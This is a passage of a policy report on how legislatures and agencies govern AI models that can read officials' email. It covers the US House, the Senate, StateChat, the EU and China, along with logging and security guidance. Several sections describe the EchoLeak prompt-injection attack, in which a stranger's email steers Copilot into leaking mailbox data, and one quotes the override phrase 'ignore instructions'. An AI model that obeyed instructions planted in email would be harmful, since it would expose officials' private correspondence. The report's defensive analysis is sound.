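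Somebody also has to respond to the alarms. If 200 officials each make 20 requests a day, and each request opens eight items, the log grows by 32,000 entries a day. A rule that wrongly flagged one entry in 1,000 would produce 32 false alarms a day, and checking them at 15 minutes each would take an analyst eight hours. A rule that covered only messages to new outside addresses would produce far fewer false alarms, but it would miss thefts by any other route.

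### The log as a target

A log that includes the full text of everything the assistant reads is as valuable to an attacker as the provider's stored conversations. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons to keep the text of requests out of general audit logs: administrators could read private material, and so could anyone who took over an administrator's account.

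Detailed logs can also create legal problems. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave about the amount of information Copilot leaves behind. If a record shows that Copilot opened a file while looking for an answer, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file, even if Copilot used it only briefly.

The provider often holds the logs as well. Google's *Access Transparency* describes a log that lets customers see when Google's staff access their content, including emails and calendar entries. But Google writes the log, so it offers limited protection against misconduct by Google itself.

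A ministry could keep identifiers and times for several years on a separate system of its own, and keep the full text for only a few weeks, requiring two people to open it. This would limit what a thief could take, but also what an investigator could learn. EchoLeak became public about five months after Aim Labs reported it. If someone had used it against the deputy minister in the first of those months, then by the time it became public the ministry would still have a record of which emails her assistant had opened, but not of the answers it showed her.

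## What have governments allowed and forbidden?

Most government approvals with public details cover AI chat windows, where staff paste in whatever they want help with. The US House of Representatives, which banned Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, has since gone further and offered some staff a version that can read their email.

### The US House reverses its ban

In June 2023 the House allowed staff limited use of the paid version of ChatGPT and banned the free one. In March 2024 its Chief Administrative Officer, whose office runs the chamber's technology, declared Microsoft's Copilot "unauthorized for House use" and said it would be removed from all House Windows devices. Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024) quotes the reason, a risk of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". The ban applied to the commercial version, and the office planned to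 evaluate a government version once Microsoft released one.

The House was worried about where its data would go, not about what a stranger's email might make Copilot do. Aim Labs didn't publish EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that uses such an email, until 15 months later.

The House reversed course in September 2025, after a review of AI that took more than two years. A working group had tried ChatGPT with dozens of House offices, FedScoop reports. According to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025), members and staff would get Copilot's chatbot with "heightened legal and data protections". A limited number of staff in each office would also get M365 Copilot, which they could connect to their email and OneDrive files. The House planned to provide up to 6,000 of these licences for a year. Low prices may have helped, because several AI companies were offering their services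 to the US government for $1, and Speaker Mike Johnson's office was discussing that price for Copilot.

Technical staff at the U.S. House of Representatives began testing M365 Copilot, the target of the EchoLeak attack, in June 2025. Aim Labs described the attack that same month, but Microsoft had fixed the flaw by then. At a House hearing late that year, lawmakers heard that 150 members' offices had licences and that every office would be able to get them the following January.

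Legal and data protections answer the objection from 2024, but they do little about hostile mail. According to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the House removed 86,754 malicious messages from mailboxes after delivery in the first half of 2026, or about 480 a day. Most were presumably ordinary phishing, and nothing suggests that any contained instructions for an assistant. But an assistant summarising an inbox could have read them before they were removed.

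When the House offered staff Copilot with access to mail, it was also still preparing to test Microsoft's sensitivity labels, one of the main controls on that access. The labels can keep Copilot away from confidential emails.

In June 2026 the House released a "secure AI chatbot" to all staff. The Chief Administrative Officer did not name the product in the report or mention a connection to email. A month later the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026) invited staff to build their own tools in a secure test environment. Some staff had already started building scheduling tools, which may eventually need access to calendars.

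### A chat window for the Senate

In 2023 the Senate let staff use three chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. A March 2026 memo approved Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for use with official Senate data. Every employee can use Copilot Chat and gets a free licence for one of the other two.

404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the full memo. According to the memo, Copilot Chat has access only to what the user puts in a prompt and "does not search internal drives, shared folders, email, Teams chats" on its own. WaTech, Washington State's technology agency, gives its own staff the same explanation and distinguishes Copilot Chat from the full M365 Copilot. A senator's aide and a congressman's aide may both have permission to use "Copilot", but the congressman's aide may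 be the only one with a version that can search the mailbox.

Under the Senate's arrangement, a stranger's email reaches Copilot Chat only if someone pastes it in. A hidden instruction in that email could still distort the summary, but it couldn't make Copilot Chat fetch another email from the mailbox.

The memo makes this promise only for Copilot Chat. ChatGPT and Gemini can connect to mail in other set-ups, and the memo doesn't mention whether the Senate has switched those connections off. The Senate's AI policy might settle the question, but it isn't public, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the requirements for approval.

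The two chambers also differ on which products they allow. The House has conditionally approved Anthropic's Claude Pro along with Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT Pro, according to a POPVOX review cited by Roll Call (2026). Claude isn't among the three tools in the Senate's memo. The Senate hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it found a problem with Claude or hadn't reviewed it.

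### Where the choice falls to each office

An approved list covers which products staff may use, but not which of their boss's emails they may put into them. AEI explains that the congressional IT departments have deliberately given little instruction on this because they want members to set the limits for their own staff.

The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff and found that they poorly understood the few existing rules, which the chambers seldom enforced. Nobody the paper asked knew of a staff member who had been formally disciplined for breaking them. The Post also notes a conflict of interest that few other employers have, because lawmakers are supposed to regulate the companies whose chatbots they use.

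Wilson (2026) told a House committee that staff at every training session were "unsure of what is permitted". Her foundation runs these sessions and wants Congress to use more technology, and people who already know the rules may be less likely to attend. But the Post's reporters reached much the same conclusion from their own interviews.

Singapore's foreign minister chose to use a home-made AI assistant that can read and send email from a Gmail account. If an American lawmaker did the same with a personal account, most of the controls that the House and Senate apply to official mail would not cover it.

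### StateChat, the State Department's own service

The State Department built a chatbot for its staff instead of choosing an existing one. Its employees wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023 (cables are formal reports in which diplomats share what they have learned at their posts). Much of the department's work is sensitive but not classified. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* explains that AI tools for the public lacked the controls the department needed. It was published by the Technology Modernization Fund, a US government fund that paid $18.2 million towards the project.

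StateChat launched in 2024. It runs on technology from Palantir and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). The State Department has more control over StateChat than over a consumer chatbot, but it still depends on outside companies.

The first version of the U.S. Department of State's StateChat had no connection to the department's internal systems and deleted each conversation after 24 hours. About 150 people tested it, and their feedback quickly showed that they needed to upload documents and use the department's own data. The department spent about a year obtaining a FISMA High authorisation, which is for unclassified federal systems where a breach would do the most harm. StateChat could then use cables, internal reports and files in SharePoint, according to a summary of the department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026).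 The summary's examples do not include mailboxes or calendars.

Connecting an assistant to diplomatic cables is a smaller risk than connecting it to an inbox. A leak of cables could be very damaging, but a stranger can't add a cable to the archive by sending an email. An attacker would have to get his words into something a diplomat quotes or uploads. That is possible, since diplomats report what outsiders tell them, but it takes more effort than emailing a deputy minister's published address.

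The department also had to convince its staff that they were allowed to use the service. Its chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, said in September 2025 that a month earlier she had still been answering the question "Is it allowable for me to use it?" By then 45,000 to 50,000 of the department's 80,000 people used StateChat, according to Government Executive's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* (2025). By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98% of US diplomatic posts, MeriTalk reports.

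### The playbook and the money for agents

In July 2026 the State Department published a playbook for other agencies based on its own experience. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026), the playbook advises agencies to settle their data and AI rules first, run small pilots with their cybersecurity teams involved, and then widen access gradually.

*State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) lists seven stages in this plan, with a rough length for each. AI agents belong to the sixth, after two to three years of groundwork, two rounds of development, a launch and a campaign to get staff using the tool. An agency that took the stages one after another would need more than three years to reach the sixth.

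The State Department is now at that point. In 2025, Fletcher gave the example of an agent that would tell her how much leave she had and also file the request. At the end of September 2026, the Technology Modernization Fund announced $17.3 million for agents that will handle help-desk work, assist with research and scenario planning, and let employees build their own agents. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reports that the project started in July and had already received over half the money.

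These uses carry very different risks. A leave request contains nothing written by outsiders, but a research agent may read web pages anyone could have written, and an agent built by an employee could do almost anything its permissions allow. The public description doesn't specify whether employees may connect their agents to email.

The main safeguard in that description is that a person will review "every automated decision". The fund also expects the project to save more than 100,000 hours a year, but time spent on review reduces that saving. If each automated task saves ten minutes, saving 100,000 hours would require 600,000 tasks a year. Reviewing each for eight seconds, as people did in Yan's study of approvals, would take only about 1,300 hours, but those people missed about two-fifths of the actions they should have blocked. Reviewing each for two minutes would take 20,000 hours,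 a fifth of the saving.

The Pentagon has moved faster. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that it opened GenAI.mil, a platform with a special version of Gemini, in December 2025 and later added ChatGPT and Grok. Wilson's *Keeping Pace* reports that Pentagon staff used the platform to create more than 103,000 agents in about five weeks in spring 2026 by describing what they wanted in ordinary language. Her examples are drafting reports, analysing images and processing financial data, not reading mail. Still, a security team would struggle to examine each agent at that rate, and the State Department will face the same problem if its employees are as keen.

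In the same newsletter, Wilson wrote that no parliament had formally approved agents for internal use. This makes sense if "agents" means autonomous ones, which could manage an inbox and send replies with nobody present. But she also describes Copilot in Outlook as an "embedded" agent, which helps with one task at a time while the user is at the keyboard, and the House had approved M365 Copilot months earlier.

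### Brussels and Beijing

In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on the work devices of its members and staff. Its IT department couldn't guarantee the security of data that some of these features sent to cloud services. The disabled features included writing assistants and automatic summaries, but ordinary mail and calendar apps kept working.

The European Parliament's reason was close to the one the US House gave in 2024, but the Parliament was dealing with features that came with the device. A software update could add an AI assistant that offered to summarise a member's documents, even if she had never chosen one or pressed "allow" on a consent screen. A list of approved products doesn't deal with that unless somebody also checks what each update adds.

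According to press reports in March 2026, China issued notices warning government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers, for security reasons. OpenClaw can take actions and has access to mail and calendars, so this comes closer than the European decision to a ban on assistants with access to accounts. But the notices covered only OpenClaw, and an employee could look for another program that does the same things.

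| Decision | Type | Main reason given | Access to mail and calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House, March 2024 | Prohibition, later reversed | Data could leak to unapproved cloud services | None, because the House blocked Copilot |
| US House, since September 2025 | Approved list | Savings and more capacity for Congress | Email, for staff with an M365 Copilot licence |
| US Senate, March 2026 | Approved list | Help with routine work | None for Copilot Chat; not public for Gemini and ChatGPT |
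| US State Department, since 2024 | Government-built service | Public tools lacked the necessary controls | Not among the data sources named; cables and SharePoint are |
| European Parliament, February 2026 | Prohibition of built-in features | Data left the device for cloud services | Ordinary mail and calendar apps unaffected |
| Chinese state bodies, March 2026 | Prohibition of one program | Security | Aimed at a program that can reach both |
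| Singapore's foreign minister, 2026 | Individual choice | Facts to hand while travelling | A Gmail account, but no calendar or ministry account listed |

### What official security guidance asks for

The Isle of Man is self-governing, and its Cyber Security Centre recommends giving an assistant as few tools and permissions as its task needs, with read-only access where possible. It advises having a person approve any external email, deletion or change of permissions. It also advises organisations to restrict who can add connectors, keep a list of the connectors in use, and log requests, tool calls, approvals and the data the assistant opened.

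A small office can list its connectors in an afternoon. It can also plan in advance how to replace an assistant's access tokens after an incident, which the centre also advises. Keeping instructions separate from retrieved text is much harder, and an office would need a design like CaMeL or FIDES to come close. The centre also suggests teaching staff to recognise phrases such as "ignore instructions", but this would not have helped against EchoLeak's ordinary-sounding email.

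The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued joint guidance on agentic AI in 2026. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and warn against giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Read literally, this would rule out starting with an assistant that can read a deputy minister's whole mailbox, but not one that can see only when she is free or busy.

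Early in 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked the public for evidence on how to secure agents and published a concept paper on how an organisation could identify an agent and control what it may do. Neither document sets requirements, but common standards for identity would help investigators work out whether an official or her assistant sent an email.

The Isle of Man, the Five Eyes agencies and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, in its advice on OpenClaw, agree on limited access and human oversight. They leave the decision about any particular official to their institution. Even Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which suggests not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable, doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable for a foreign minister's inbox.

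### Keep it out, connect it, or offer staff something else?

The attacks on Copilot support the case for keeping assistants out of senior officials' mail. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, but in summer 2026 researchers again took data from Copilot with a single email. An assistant with no connection to the mailbox can't fetch a private email, whatever an attacker writes, and officials can still use a chat window for speeches and research. However, no public case shows a spy stealing an official's mail through the official's own assistant, so a ban gives up a certain benefit to avoid a risk that nobody has measured.

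Good laboratory evidence supports connecting assistants under restrictions. In several tests, flow checks stopped every attack, even when the model was fooled. The State Department's experience also suggests that a demanding security review need not deter users, since more than three-quarters of its workforce now uses StateChat. But that review covered cables and files, so the House's connected version of Copilot is a closer example. No theft through it is publicly known, but that is weak evidence of safety, for the same reasons that "no known exploitation" was weak evidence about EchoLeak.

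The remaining argument is that if a ministry offers no AI tools, its staff will use whatever unapproved ones they can find, and the ministry will have no contract, no log and no way to cut off access. The Vercel break-in supports this, because it began with an employee who had connected a work account to an outside AI product that Vercel hadn't bought. In a much milder case, Zack Florman, a congresswoman's communications director, used his own Gemini subscription to build a tool that alerts staff to changes in the House schedule. He built it in his own time, and it put no private mail at risk because it reads public websites, but it shows how easily a motivated aide can build an assistant.

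Nobody has published a count of unapproved use before and after an institution provides its own tool, which is the evidence this argument most needs. StateChat's figures show that people use it, but not whether they have stopped using other tools. The figures for its benefits are also inconsistent. Users report saving an average of two hours a week. If all 62,000 did so, the total would be about 6.4 million hours a year, more than three times the Technology Modernization Fund's projection of nearly 2 million for 2026. Many of those users probably open it only occasionally, and some may still prefer another chatbot.

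The argument also supports less than its advocates sometimes suggest. An approved chat window gives an aide a safer place to paste a draft speech, which removes one reason to use a free chatbot, but it doesn't help an official who wants her inbox sorted. To justify connecting her mailbox to an approved assistant, a ministry would have to believe that she would otherwise connect it to a less secure one, and its administrators can block most such connections on official accounts. They can't block an assistant on a private Gmail account, where a determined minister would probably put one.
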